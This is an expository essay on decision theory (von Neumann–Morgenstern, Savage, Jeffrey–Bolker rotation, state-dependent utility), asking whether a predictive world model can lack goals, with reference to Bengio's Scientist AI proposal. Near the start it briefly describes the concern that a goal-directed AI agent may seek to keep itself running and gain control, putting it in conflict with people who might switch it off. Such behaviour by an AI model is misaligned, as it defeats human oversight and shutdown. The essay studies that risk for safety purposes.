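# Can a world model be free of goals? Belief, desire and the design of non-agentic predictors

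## What it would mean for a world model to have no goals

A world model is a system's account of how the world works. The system uses it to assign probabilities to answers to questions, including questions about what would follow from an action. A weather service's forecasting model is a narrow world model, and a person has a broad but patchy one. People use their world models to pursue goals, and so do the AI agents that companies now build. Some researchers want to build an AI system with a very good world model and no goals.

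A world model with no goals would be useful for estimating whether a drug will work, or whether another AI system's next action will hurt anybody. It would also lack a motive for harm, because the reasons that might lead an AI agent to harm people come from its having a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard worry that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to keep itself running and to gain control over its surroundings, since both would help it achieve that goal. This can bring the agent into conflict with the people who might switch it off.

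A world model without goals is easy to imagine. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a delivery drone. The same drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, and a drone with a harmless goal and a bad map may set the pizza down in traffic. The map and the goal look like separate parts here, and an engineer could change either one without changing the other.

Decision theory, which gives belief and desire their usual mathematical definitions, complicates the idea of a world model without goals. In its best-known versions, a theorist infers an agent's beliefs and desires together from the agent's preferences. If a belief is only something inferred in this way, a system with no preferences would seem to have no beliefs either.

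### Belief and desire in a decision table

In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), with invented numbers, a woman going for a walk wonders whether to take an umbrella.

| | No rain (probability 0.6) | Rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | very comfortable walk (10) | miserable wet walk (0) | 6 |
| Take the umbrella | comfortable walk (7) | comfortable walk (7) | 7 |

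The columns are states, the features of the world that she cannot control and is unsure about. Each cell contains an outcome followed by a number, its utility, which measures how good that outcome is for her. The probabilities represent her credences, or degrees of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* informally describes credences as capturing how an agent takes the world to be and utilities as capturing how she would like it to be.

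The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of its state. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and taking it has an expected utility of 7. Her preference relation is her ranking of the options, written A ≽ B when A is at least as good as B for her. In expected utility theory, A ≽ B exactly when the expected utility of A is at least that of B.

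A neighbour who sees her take the umbrella, and knows nothing else about her, cannot separate her credence from her utilities, because both went into the choice. With the utilities in the table, she prefers to take it whenever she puts the chance of rain above 0.3. If she minded a wet walk less, and rated it 5 instead of 0, she would prefer to take it only above 0.6. So the neighbour cannot tell whether she hates getting wet and thinks rain fairly unlikely, or hardly minds and is nearly sure of rain. Much of decision theory rests on the hope that a large enough set of preferences will separate credences from utilities.

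### Representation theorems and the words "as if"

That hope takes the form of representation theorems. These theorems start with only a ranking of preferences and prove that, if the preferences obey certain axioms, one can describe them as maximising expected utility for some numerical probabilities and utilities.

The classic theorem does not settle what its numbers stand for. On Levine's gloss, an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves "as if" it were maximising the expectation of a utility function. The agent might calculate expected utilities, follow habits, or consult a table that somebody else wrote. Elliott's draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* distinguishes constructivists from realists. Constructivists take the preferences as fundamental and treat the probabilities as a way of describing a pattern in them. Realists hold that credences are psychologically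 real and help to cause the preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* lean towards realism, on the ground that real beliefs and desires would best explain why somebody's preferences fit the pattern. The inference from preferences to real beliefs needs that appeal to explanation. As Zynda (2000) pointed out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, the preferences that let a theorist represent someone as having probabilities also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability.

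The "as if" reading is a problem for anyone designing an AI system because it can attribute goals to trivial programs. An observer can describe a program that prints 0.4 for every input as maximising a utility function that assigns 1 to printing 0.4 and 0 to printing anything else. The description fits perfectly but is uninformative. "Goal-free" should therefore not mean that no utility function fits the system's behaviour, because on that definition even this program has a goal.

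### Where the probabilities come from

Not every representation theorem ties belief to desire. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the most famous one in 1944, and there the probabilities are given in advance. Their agent ranks lotteries, and each lottery comes with the chance of every prize stated on the ticket. They put four axioms on the ranking:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
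- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: small changes in probability do not produce abrupt reversals.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same further lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone.

If the ranking obeys all four, there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that, for any lotteries L and M,

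L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where L(ω) is the chance that L gives to outcome ω. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, much like a temperature scale.

The 7 in the umbrella table could come from the same method. We set the utility of the very comfortable walk at 10 and that of the miserable one at 0. We then offer the woman a choice between a comfortable walk for certain and a lottery between the other two, and adjust the chances until she does not care which option she gets. If that happens when the lottery gives a 70 per cent chance of the very comfortable walk, the comfortable walk has utility 7.

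All of this measures her desires. It doesn't test her beliefs, because the chances are stated on the ticket. An agent that is indifferent between all lotteries also satisfies the four axioms, with a utility function that assigns the same number to every outcome, and the chances stay the same. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a goal-free world model, but it doesn't help us build one either, since it takes the probabilities as an input.

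Most real decisions don't come with stated probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit. She may have weather statistics for the region, but she still has to judge how far they apply to today. For cases like hers, Frank Ramsey (in 1926), Leonard Savage (1954) and Richard Jeffrey (1965) each set out to derive both probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences. Bradley (2004) argues in *Ramsey's representation theorem* that Ramsey's version is best understood as a solution to the problem of measuring partial belief. In a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey replaced his earlier psychological interpretation of probability with one that treats it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

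Savage would offer the woman two bets. One pays £10 if it rains, the other pays £10 if it stays dry, and each pays nothing otherwise. If she prefers the bet on dry weather, then by Savage's definition she finds dry weather more likely. With enough such bets and enough axioms, he obtains a single probability function, provided a prize is worth the same to her whatever the weather. Jeffrey drops the division between states and outcomes and lets the agent rank propositions of every kind, but then several probability functions can fit one ranking.

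Only theorems of this kind, which derive probabilities from preferences, are a problem for a goal-free world model. Suppose the woman cared about nothing. She would be indifferent between the two bets, and between any other two. By Savage's definition, she would then find rain exactly as likely as dry weather, and a certainty exactly as likely as an impossibility, which no probability function allows. Savage excludes such agents with an axiom, P5, which requires that the agent strictly prefer at least one option to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats P5 as a structural assumption and doubts that rationality requires it. It adds that a definition of comparative belief should allow for a person who is indifferent to everything but still thinks some things more likely than others.

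How serious this is for a goal-free world model depends on whether Savage defined belief or found a way to measure it. If he defined it, a system without preferences has no beliefs, and the project fails. If he found a way to measure it, the method merely fails in this case, as a bathroom scale in orbit reads zero even though the astronaut on it has mass. The measurement reading seems more natural, and Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that representation theorems cannot characterise degrees of belief and utilities. But anyone who adopts that reading needs another account of what fixes a system's probabilities.

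### Scientist AI

The most developed attempt to build such a system is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed in February 2025. Since June 2025 the work has continued at LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded. The 2025 paper describes a system that explains the world from observations instead of acting in it, and that could help scientists, check the proposed actions of AI agents, and assist in research on safer AI. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical account from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues state the principle behind it, which is that a system can understand the world to any depth without having preferences about how it unfolds. On their account, an agent needs intelligence, a range of possible actions, and goal-directedness, and they want a system with a great deal of intelligence and very little of the other two. It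 should still be able to predict what agents will do, just as a historian can explain a general's plans without sharing the general's goals.

### Three senses of "goal-free"

People who call a predictor goal-free can mean at least three different things by it.

They may mean that its probabilities are definite whatever utilities one pairs them with. Bayesian inference gives the standard example. A prior is the set of probabilities held before the data, and the posterior is the set that results from conditioning the prior on the data. Suppose it rains on a quarter of days, so that the woman's prior for rain is 0.25. Her barometer falls before 80 per cent of wet days and 40 per cent of dry ones, and this morning it has fallen. Her posterior is

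(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4) = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

The sum contains no utilities. The answer is 0.4 whether she loves rain or hates it, although a different prior would have changed it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets the same kind of target for its system on a much larger scale. The target is Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ), where P₀ is the prior and Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n observations.

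"Goal-free" may also mean that the system does not choose its answers for their effects. For example, a forecaster may know that her warnings of a petrol shortage send drivers to the pumps, and she may allow for this in her forecast, but she may not give a low number in order to keep the roads clear. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues turn this idea into a test of symmetry. The test swaps possible futures that share the same past and that the prior treats as equally likely. A question about one future must then get the same number as the matching question about the other.

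A system is goal-free in the remaining sense if the training that produced it did not select for effects. One company fits a forecasting model to a fixed archive of old weather records. Another releases twenty versions of its model and keeps the one whose forecasts led to the most umbrella sales. Only the first company's model is goal-free in this sense. Bengio and colleagues require that nothing in training reward or select a predictor because of what its answers would lead to, and they apply this to the choice between saved versions as well as to the training objective.

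A predictor can have definite probabilities whatever its utilities and still choose its answers for their effects. For example, a forecaster whose posterior probability of rain is 0.4 might announce 0.7 because she owns shares in an umbrella factory.

Even a predictor that nobody selected for its effects can give answers that favour one future over another. Suppose two banks have records that are alike in every respect that bears on their future, and depositors run from whichever bank looks weaker. A predictor trained on a fixed archive could, through a leftover quirk of training, give one bank a 12 per cent chance of failing and the other 10 per cent. Its answers would then favour the failure of the first bank, although the evidence is the same for both. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor can fail their symmetry test simply by making lopsided errors.

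A predictor can also pass the symmetry test even if its training selected for effects. Bengio and colleagues note that constant predictors pass trivially, and one that answers 0.5 to every question is an example. A company might still have picked that predictor from a hundred candidates because users who heard "0.5" kept coming back. Its answers also carry no information about the world, so passing the test doesn't show that a world model is good.

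Training that takes no account of effects can still fail to produce definite probabilities. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, has no goal if it is trained in the ordinary way, on the likelihood of the data, but has a preference if it places double the weight on one class. Suppose the classes are "rain" and "dry", and the designer doubles the weight on rain only because the archive has few wet days. Where the evidence supports 0.4, an output of about 0.57 now scores best. Like the neighbour watching the umbrella, someone who sees only the 0.57 cannot tell whether it reflects a probability of 0.4 with rain counted double or a probability of 0.57 with both classes counted equally.

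The differences between these three properties matter for Scientist AI because Bengio and colleagues do not claim all three for the same object. They prove that the ideal posterior passes their symmetry test. They call this "too much to hope for" in a predictor that is still in training, and ask instead that the training process favour no outcome. A user of the finished system would care most about whether its answers are influenced by the effects those answers would have. To prevent that influence, the design relies on how the predictor was trained and how closely it matches the posterior.

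## How the same preferences fit different probabilities

Even if the neighbour in the umbrella example knew all the woman's preferences, including how she would rank bets that nobody will ever offer her, he could still get her probabilities wrong. In Jeffrey's theory, different sets of probabilities can fit the same preferences, and how much they can differ depends on how widely her desires range. In Savage's theory, almost any probabilities can fit, unless the neighbour assumes something about her desires that none of her choices could confirm.

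### Jeffrey's theory of desirability

In *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey has an agent rank propositions, such as "it rains" and "I take the umbrella". On the reading in Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, the ranking concerns news: A ≽ B when she would be at least as glad to learn that A is true as to learn that B is. Jeffrey's name for the utility of a proposition is desirability, or des for short. If A and B cannot both be true, desirability follows an averaging rule:

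des(A or B) = [prob(A)·des(A) + prob(B)·des(B)] / [prob(A) + prob(B)].

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, applies the rule to a swim with friends. Suppose a swim without cramp has probability 0.45 and desirability 10, and a swim with cramp has probability 0.05 and desirability −20. The swim as a whole then has desirability (4.5 − 1)/0.5 = 7. But the −20 is also an average, since a swimmer with cramp may or may not drown. The mathematician Ethan Bolker, who gave the theory its axioms, assumed that every proposition can be divided further in this way. So every desirability in the theory already includes beliefs, unlike the numbers in the cells of the umbrella table, which stood for desire alone.

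Bolker's axioms require a complete, transitive and continuous ranking, plus two further conditions. The averaging axiom puts "A or B" strictly between A and B whenever she prefers one to the other. The impartiality axiom concerns a test for equal probability. The test uses two propositions that she finds equally desirable and a third that she likes better, no two of which can both be true. She compares "the first or the third" with "the second or the third". The more probable the less desirable proposition in each pair is, the less desirable the pair becomes, so if she is indifferent between the pairs, the first two propositions must be equally probable. The axiom requires the test to give the same answer whichever third proposition she uses.

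This test compares the probabilities of propositions that the agent finds equally desirable. Because it does not apply to propositions she likes to different degrees, the same preferences can fit different probabilities in Jeffrey's theory.

Bolker proved that any ranking obeying his axioms has at least one pair of functions, prob and des, that fits it. He also proved that a second pair, PROB and DES, fits the same ranking exactly when there are four numbers a, b, c and d such that

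DES = (a·des + b) / (c·des + d) and PROB = prob·(c·des + d),

with three conditions on the numbers:

- ad − bc > 0, which keeps the ranking the right way up.
- c·des(T) + d = 1, where T is a proposition that is bound to be true, such as "it rains or it doesn't". This makes the probabilities add up to 1.
- c·des(A) + d > 0 for every proposition A in the ranking, which keeps the probabilities positive.

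If c is 0, then d is 1, the probabilities stay the same, and only the zero point and unit of desirability change. Any other value of c changes the probabilities too. Broome simplifies the formulas by setting the desirability of T to 0 in both pairs. Then b = 0 and d = 1, and the new probability is prob·(1 + c·des).

### A traveller in two possible worlds

A traveller reaches a fork in the road. She may be in Left World, where the left path leads to a feast and the right path to robbers. Or she may be in Right World, where the left path leads to a bog and the right path to a decent inn. She gives each combination of world and path a probability of 1/4. (Bolker's theorem requires propositions that can be split without end, so we can suppose that each combination splits further according to coin tosses she doesn't care about.) The table shows her original probabilities and desirabilities, followed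 by the new ones given by a = 1, b = 0, c = −0.5 and d = 1.

| | prob | des | PROB | DES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left path (feast) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Left World, right path (robbers) | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.667 |
| Right World, left path (bog) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.4 |
| Right World, right path (inn) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.667 |
| She goes left | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.286 |
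| She goes right | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5625 | −0.222 |

For the feast, the factor 1 + c·des is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so its probability halves and its desirability doubles. The robbers become more probable and less undesirable. Left is the better path on both descriptions, and every other comparison between propositions is also the same.

Her beliefs about the world differ between the two descriptions. On the original description, her choice of path is unrelated to which world she is in. On the new one, going left is evidence for Right World. If she goes left, the probability of Left World falls from 0.5 to 0.125/0.4375, or about 0.29, and if she goes right, it rises to about 0.67. These are different opinions on a matter of fact, and someone could check which was correct by following a large number of such travellers. Someone who knew only the traveller's preferences could not tell which opinion she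 held.

One can draw the change on graph paper. Each proposition is an arrow from the origin. Its horizontal coordinate is the proposition's probability, and its vertical coordinate is probability times desirability, which Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, calls the proposition's value. The arrow's slope is therefore the proposition's desirability. Joining two incompatible propositions with "or" means laying their arrows end to end, because their probabilities add and so do their values. The slope of the combined arrow lies between the slopes of the other two, as the averaging axiom requires.

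The feast's arrow moves from (0.25, 0.25) to (0.125, 0.25), and the robbers' arrow moves from (0.25, −0.25) to (0.375, −0.25). All the arrows keep their height, but those that point up shift left and those that point down shift right. The new coordinates still add up when arrows are laid end to end, so the new pair obeys the averaging rule. The slopes also stay in the same order, because a slope of x becomes (ax + b)/(cx + d), which always increases with x when ad − bc is positive. Changes of this kind are nicknamed "Jeffrey–Bolker rotation" because one way to produce them is to rotate the whole picture and rescale it.

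### How far the probabilities can move

When two propositions are equally desirable, the same factor multiplies both probabilities, so their ratio stays the same. A proposition exactly as desirable as T keeps its probability. For example, the desirability of Left World is the average of a feast and robbers, which is 0, so its probability is 0.5 in every pair that fits the traveller's ranking, and only its connection with her choice of path changes.

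For other propositions, the range of her desires limits how far the probability can vary. The traveller's desirabilities run from −1 to 1, and 1 + c·des has to stay positive for all of them, so c must lie strictly between −1 and 1. The probability of the feast can therefore be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, and that of the bog anywhere between 0.125 and 0.375. The neighbour can still be sure, for instance, that she thinks the feast less likely than not. Joyce calls a comparison "manifest" when all the fitting pairs agree on it.

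If her ranking also contained a glory worth 100 and a horror worth −100, both very improbable, c would have to lie between −0.01 and 0.01. The probability of the feast would then be within one per cent of 0.25. A wider range of utilities therefore lets us infer beliefs from preferences more precisely, even beliefs about everyday matters.

If her desirabilities have no upper or lower bound, her probabilities are unique. Any positive c would give some sufficiently awful proposition a negative probability, and any negative c would do the same to some sufficiently wonderful one, so c must be 0. Uniqueness requires both bounds to be missing. If only the upper one is, c can still be positive, and a positive c turns the desirabilities into a bounded set, because des/(1 + c·des) never reaches 1/c. Broome takes this as a sign that unbounded desirability need not mean extreme desirability. He also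 finds no intuitive account in Bolker or Jeffrey of what would make a person's preferences unbounded in both directions.

Joyce thinks that rational people never have such preferences, partly because of the St Petersburg paradox, a game whose prizes grow so fast that its expected utility is infinite. He therefore expects Jeffrey's theory to leave probabilities open in the ordinary case. But he doesn't regard this as a serious defect, because a little information about belief repairs it. Suppose the neighbour somehow learned the traveller's true probability for the feast. He could then solve for c:

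c = (true probability − prob) / (prob·des).

If the true probability is 0.125, this gives (0.125 − 0.25)/(0.25 × 1) = −0.5, and all her other probabilities follow. Joyce's own theorem uses a ranking of propositions by how confident the agent is in them. If that ranking and its relation to her preferences satisfy suitable axioms, exactly one probability function fits both. The theorem helps only if facts about confidence can come from something other than preference, and whether they can depends on what beliefs are.

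### Savage's theorem and the value of a prize

Savage's theory gets unique probabilities without unbounded desires by requiring the agent to have more preferences. She must rank acts, and any assignment of outcomes to states counts as an act. The traveller would have to rank an act that brings her a feast in Right World and a bog in Left World, whatever the paths there are like. Broome's example is a gamble that produces fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. No coin can do that, so a person who ranks the gamble has to imagine a world that works differently from her own. In Jeffrey's theory she keeps her actual beliefs about what causes what, which Jeffrey considered the theory's main advantage.

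If the ranking of acts obeys Savage's axioms, there are a probability function p and a utility function u such that, for any acts f and g,

f ≽ g exactly when Σ p(s)·u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s)·u(g(s)),

where f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s. The utilities are unique apart from their zero point and unit, and the probabilities are unique outright. Joyce calls the way such theories obtain their uniqueness "mostly smoke and mirrors". His complaint is about acts that yield something equally desirable in every state, since for many pairs of events no plausible act of that kind exists.

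Even if we grant Savage all the acts he assumes, the probabilities are unique only among representations in which a prize is worth the same in every state. The formula includes this assumption because u depends on the outcome, not the state.

Suppose a woman who sells umbrellas from a stall is indifferent between Savage's two bets, one paying £10 if it rains and the other £10 if it stays dry. By his definition, she thinks rain and dry weather equally likely. But she may be nearly sure of rain and value the £10 much less on wet days, when she sells plenty of umbrellas, than on dry days, when she needs the money. The two descriptions compare as follows, with the utility of winning nothing set at 0.

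| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| First description: probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First description: utility of £10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second description: probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second description: utility of £10 | 5.56 | 50 |
| Probability × utility, on either description | 5 | 5 |

Her choices between bets depend only on the products in the last row, so they cannot distinguish the two descriptions. The general recipe is short. Let p′ be any other probability function that gives positive probability to the same states as p. Define a state-dependent utility v, which varies with the state as well as the outcome, by

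v(x, s) = p(s)·u(x) / p′(s).

Then p′(s)·v(x, s) = p(s)·u(x) in every state, so every act keeps the same expected utility and the same rank. The same difficulty arose with the classifier whose output of 0.57 mixed a probability with a weight on one class.

The two descriptions still imply the same preferences after new evidence, as long as both assign that evidence the same probability in each state. Suppose she has a barometer like the walker's, which is twice as likely to fall before a wet day as before a dry one, and it falls. Her probability for rain rises from 0.5 to 0.67 on the first description, and from 0.9 to 0.95 on the second. On both, the bet on rain is now worth twice the bet on dry weather.

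Savage's axioms place some limits on how her desires can vary with the weather. They exclude someone who wants money on dry days and would pay to be rid of it on wet ones, but they allow someone who wants it on both and needs it more on one. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, explains why no stricter axiom can exclude this second case. Such an axiom restricts preferences among acts, and the two descriptions imply exactly the same ones.

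The new probabilities can differ from the old ones in almost any respect. Elliott's draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* points out that they can change the order of likelihood among events, and that two events which were equally likely can become unequally likely. Baccelli adds that, with a finite number of states, one could give every agent who satisfies the axioms the same uniform probabilities and put all the differences between the agents into their utilities. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a world model's probabilities can be definite whatever utilities one pairs with them, because in a theory that starts from choices between acts, changing the utilities always allows the probabilities to change too.

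An agent's preferences may not even settle which events she gives zero probability. Hardly anybody would pay for a ticket that wins £1,000 if the world ends tonight. Someone who refuses the ticket may think the event impossible, or may think it quite likely and see no use for the money. Baccelli shows that choices do not distinguish an impossible state from one in which the agent finds all outcomes equally good. An event that affects her preferences between bets must have a positive probability, but one that doesn't can have any probability below 1.

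The umbrella seller's bets reveal much more about her desires than about her beliefs. In every state that affects her choices, all the descriptions rank the prizes in the same order and agree on the relative sizes of the gaps between them and on how averse to risk she is. Baccelli notes that most decision theorists think measuring utility involves nothing more than this. An observer who collects enough of her bets can learn a good deal about what she wants on a wet day, but almost nothing about how likely she thinks a wet day is.

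### Dollars, yen and the price of a slump

A natural reply is to adopt the representation with state-independent utilities as a convention, since Savage's theorem guarantees that it exists. An example published by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane in 1990 poses a problem for this reply. It has three possible states, in which a dollar is worth 100, 125 and 150 yen. The agent can change money at whatever rate turns out to hold. She is indifferent between three tickets, each of which pays one dollar in a different state and nothing otherwise. If a dollar is worth the same to her in every state, her probabilities are 1/3 each.

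Now describe the same tickets in yen. They pay 100 yen in the first state, 125 in the second and 150 in the third, and she is still indifferent between them. If it is the yen that is worth the same to her in every state, and twice as many yen are twice as good, then

100·p₁ = 125·p₂ = 150·p₃.

The solution is 15/37, 12/37 and 10/37, or about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27, although she has not changed her mind about anything. One set of probabilities assumes that her utility for dollars is the same in every state, and the other assumes this for yen. The two assumptions cannot both be true, because the exchange rate differs between the states. The convention therefore doesn't settle her probabilities until somebody decides which currency it applies to, and her choices between tickets don't show which one that should be.

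Financial analysts redescribe probabilities like this on purpose. Suppose that a boom and a slump are equally likely next year and that interest rates are zero. A ticket that pays £1 in a slump might sell for 60p, and one that pays £1 in a boom for 40p, because people are poorer in a slump and value an extra pound more. An analyst can treat 0.6 and 0.4 as if they were probabilities. Analysts call them the risk-neutral measure, because they make the price of every contract equal to its expected payout. A contract that pays £10 in a slump and £30 in a boom should cost 0.6 × £10 + 0.4 × £30 = £18, although its expected payout by the ordinary probabilities is £20. The 0.6 is the probability of a slump, 0.5, multiplied by a weight of 1.2 on money in a slump, so an analyst can use it to price contracts without thinking that a slump is more likely than a boom.

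The mixed number is also good enough for predicting choices. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) traces the habit of assuming state-independent utility to early decision theory, which aimed to predict choices among acts and to define subjective probability soundly, rather than to study people's actual beliefs. When applied economists later became interested in actual beliefs, they adopted the definition unchanged. According to the paper, the assumption is reasonable only if one is confident that the agent has no stake in which state occurs. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) lists research areas where people often do have a stake, including insurance, legal judgments, house purchases and medical decisions. For example, a patient's willingness to bet on her own recovery depends partly on what money would be worth to her if she did not recover.

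### Recovering beliefs from richer choices

Economists have tried to avoid the problem by using preferences that Savage's acts don't cover. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) use the preferences an agent would have if the states had certain hypothetical probabilities. They require these preferences to be consistent with her actual ones, then derive probabilities and state-dependent utilities together. But the hypothetical probabilities are chosen arbitrarily, and *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) concludes that the derivation therefore doesn't guarantee a unique result. The same paper finds that an axiom system by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one.

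Karni and Schmeidler first set out their approach in a 1980 working paper. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* generalises it by giving the agent two rankings, one of acts and one of lotteries. The lotteries have stated chances, and each prize combines a state and an outcome, such as "a dry day and £10". The two rankings must agree within each state.

The umbrella seller can show how the second ranking helps. We ask her to imagine two lotteries, each with an even chance of a wet or a dry day. One pays £10 if the day is dry, and the other pays £10 if it is wet. If the first description in the table is right, she is indifferent between them. If the second is right, she strongly prefers the lottery that pays on the dry day, and by adjusting the chances we could find out that the £10 matters nine times as much to her on a dry day as on a wet one. Since she is indifferent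 between the actual bets, she must in that case think rain nine times as likely as dry weather, so her probability for rain is 0.9.

The method's weakness is that nobody can run these lotteries, because nobody can hand out a dry day as a prize. The neighbour has to rely on the seller's report of what she would choose. If he trusts that report, he could simply ask her how likely she thinks rain is.

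Another approach studies agents who can influence what happens. A person's efforts to make a state more likely may show how much she wants it, which is information that bets don't provide. Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, replaces Savage's states with the effects of a person's actions. He uses the person's choices to derive the probabilities she gives to each effect, before and after new information, and argues that Savage's theory allows no equivalent result.

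Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* also shows why the difference matters. An insurer who ascribes the wrong probabilities and utilities to a customer may get the customer's preferences wrong once new information arrives. The insurer might then offer a revised policy that the customer gladly accepts but that no longer provides the intended incentives. The barometer could not expose a wrong description of the umbrella seller, who only placed bets, but a wrong description can lead to wrong predictions when people's own actions matter.

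Influence doesn't always help, though. Baccelli considers agents whose efforts change the probabilities at some cost to themselves, as when a manager works harder to make a good year more likely. The change in the probabilities and the cost can cancel out, so that an observer sees nothing unusual. In one of his examples, an act pays 49, 25 or 1, depending on the state. With probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and a utility equal to the payment, it is worth the same as 25 for certain. It is also worth 25 for certain with probabilities of 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35 and a utility equal to the square root of the payment:

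(12 × 7 + 17 × 5 + 6 × 1)/35 = 5 = √25.

The probabilities in this second version lean towards the better payments, as they might if the agent had worked to get them. Baccelli shows that other acts can have such versions too, each with its own probabilities and utility function, while the overall ranking still satisfies Savage's axioms. The observer can then no longer identify even the agent's desires. So even if the agent believes that she has some influence, the observer also needs to know what she gives up by using it.

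### News that no act can deliver

In Jeffrey's theory, only one number, c, is free to vary, and the traveller's desires confine it to an interval. One true probability was therefore enough to pin down all of her beliefs. In Savage's theory, if an agent has a thousand states, none of them null, we can choose 999 of the probabilities freely, as long as all thousand are positive and add up to 1. To resolve the umbrella seller's kind of ambiguity, we would need to know how much is at stake in every state.

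If Left World and Right World are states in Savage's sense, the traveller's probability for Left World can rise from 0.5 to 0.9 without changing the expected utility of going left. The compensating utilities are 0.56 for the feast, −0.56 for the robbers, −2.5 for the bog and 2.5 for the inn. Going left then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.56 − 0.1 × 2.5, or about 0.25, as before. In Jeffrey's theory this change is impossible, because the probability of Left World stays at 0.5 whatever c is.

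Jeffrey's traveller ranks some pieces of news that Savage's traveller never has to compare. She would rather learn that she is in Left World and heading for the feast, which has a desirability of 1, than that she is in Right World and heading for the inn, which has 0.5. The new utilities reverse this preference, since the inn now scores 2.5 and the feast 0.56. The preferences of Savage's traveller don't reveal the reversal, because she chooses among acts and no act lets her choose which world she is in.

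This makes Jeffrey's theory look better at separating belief from desire, but the extra preferences it uses are hard to observe. They concern how the world is, and people seldom get to act on such preferences. To find out whether the traveller would rather be in Left World on the way to a feast or in Right World on the way to an inn, the neighbour would have to ask her or watch her face when she hears the news.

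## Whether beliefs can be fixed without preferences

The umbrella seller's bets are equally consistent with her assigning rain a probability of 0.5 or 0.9. Constructivists think that once we know all her preferences, there is nothing more to know about what she believes. Realists think she has some definite opinion about the rain and that her bets are incomplete evidence of it. Only the realist view easily allows for a world model without goals.

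### The case for preferences alone

No bet could decide between the two numbers, so the constructivist can ask what would make either one correct. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that even if a person's beliefs are psychologically real and have numerical probabilities, nobody can test whether Savage's theory has found those probabilities. The constructivist goes further and gives up the assumption that there are such probabilities to find.

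For the constructivist, preferences are the underlying facts, and the way we split them into probabilities and utilities depends on a convention, much as splitting a walk into northward and eastward parts depends on whether we use true or magnetic north. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, describes this as the standard reading of Savage and Jeffrey, on which having certain probabilities and utilities just is having preferences that match the resulting expected utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that revealed preference theory, a related view that identifies preferences with patterns of choice, still has defenders, at least for use in empirical economics.

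If the constructivist is right, a world model without goals has no content of its own. Suppose a system is indifferent between all propositions. In Jeffrey's theory, the propositions then all have the same desirability, and the averaging rule holds whatever their probabilities are. Every probability function fits the system equally well, so there is no reason to attribute any particular one to it.

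### Probability as part of how an agent decides

A version of this view has circulated since 2009 on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI. In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai discusses an observation by another contributor, Vladimir Nesov, that two probability functions can replace a probability function and a utility function.

The traveller at the fork shows how. Her original probabilities, P, were 0.25 for each of the feast, the robbers, the bog and the inn. We can shift and rescale her desirabilities so that they are all positive and average 1, which gives 1.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25. Multiplying these by P gives a second set of numbers, Q, which are 0.375, 0.125, 0.1875 and 0.3125. These also add up to 1, so Q has the form of a probability function. She prefers whichever option has the higher ratio of Q to P, which is 1.125 for going left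 and 0.875 for going right. The arithmetic does not determine that P is her beliefs and Q her wants, and we can mix the two. For example, 2P − Q gives 0.125, 0.375, 0.3125 and 0.1875, which are the rival probabilities that fitted her ranking before.

Dai therefore asks why people divide their preferences into beliefs and values, and raises the possibility, without calling it likely, that the division is an accident of human evolution. The question matters for proposals such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which an AI would work out what an idealised humanity would want. The AI would correct people's beliefs but respect their values, so it would have to tell the two apart. Two possible advantages of the usual division come up in the discussion under the post. With a probability function and a utility function, new evidence changes only the probability function, whereas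 with P and Q it changes both. And if people share a prior and differ only in their utilities, one of them can tell another her posterior instead of all her evidence.

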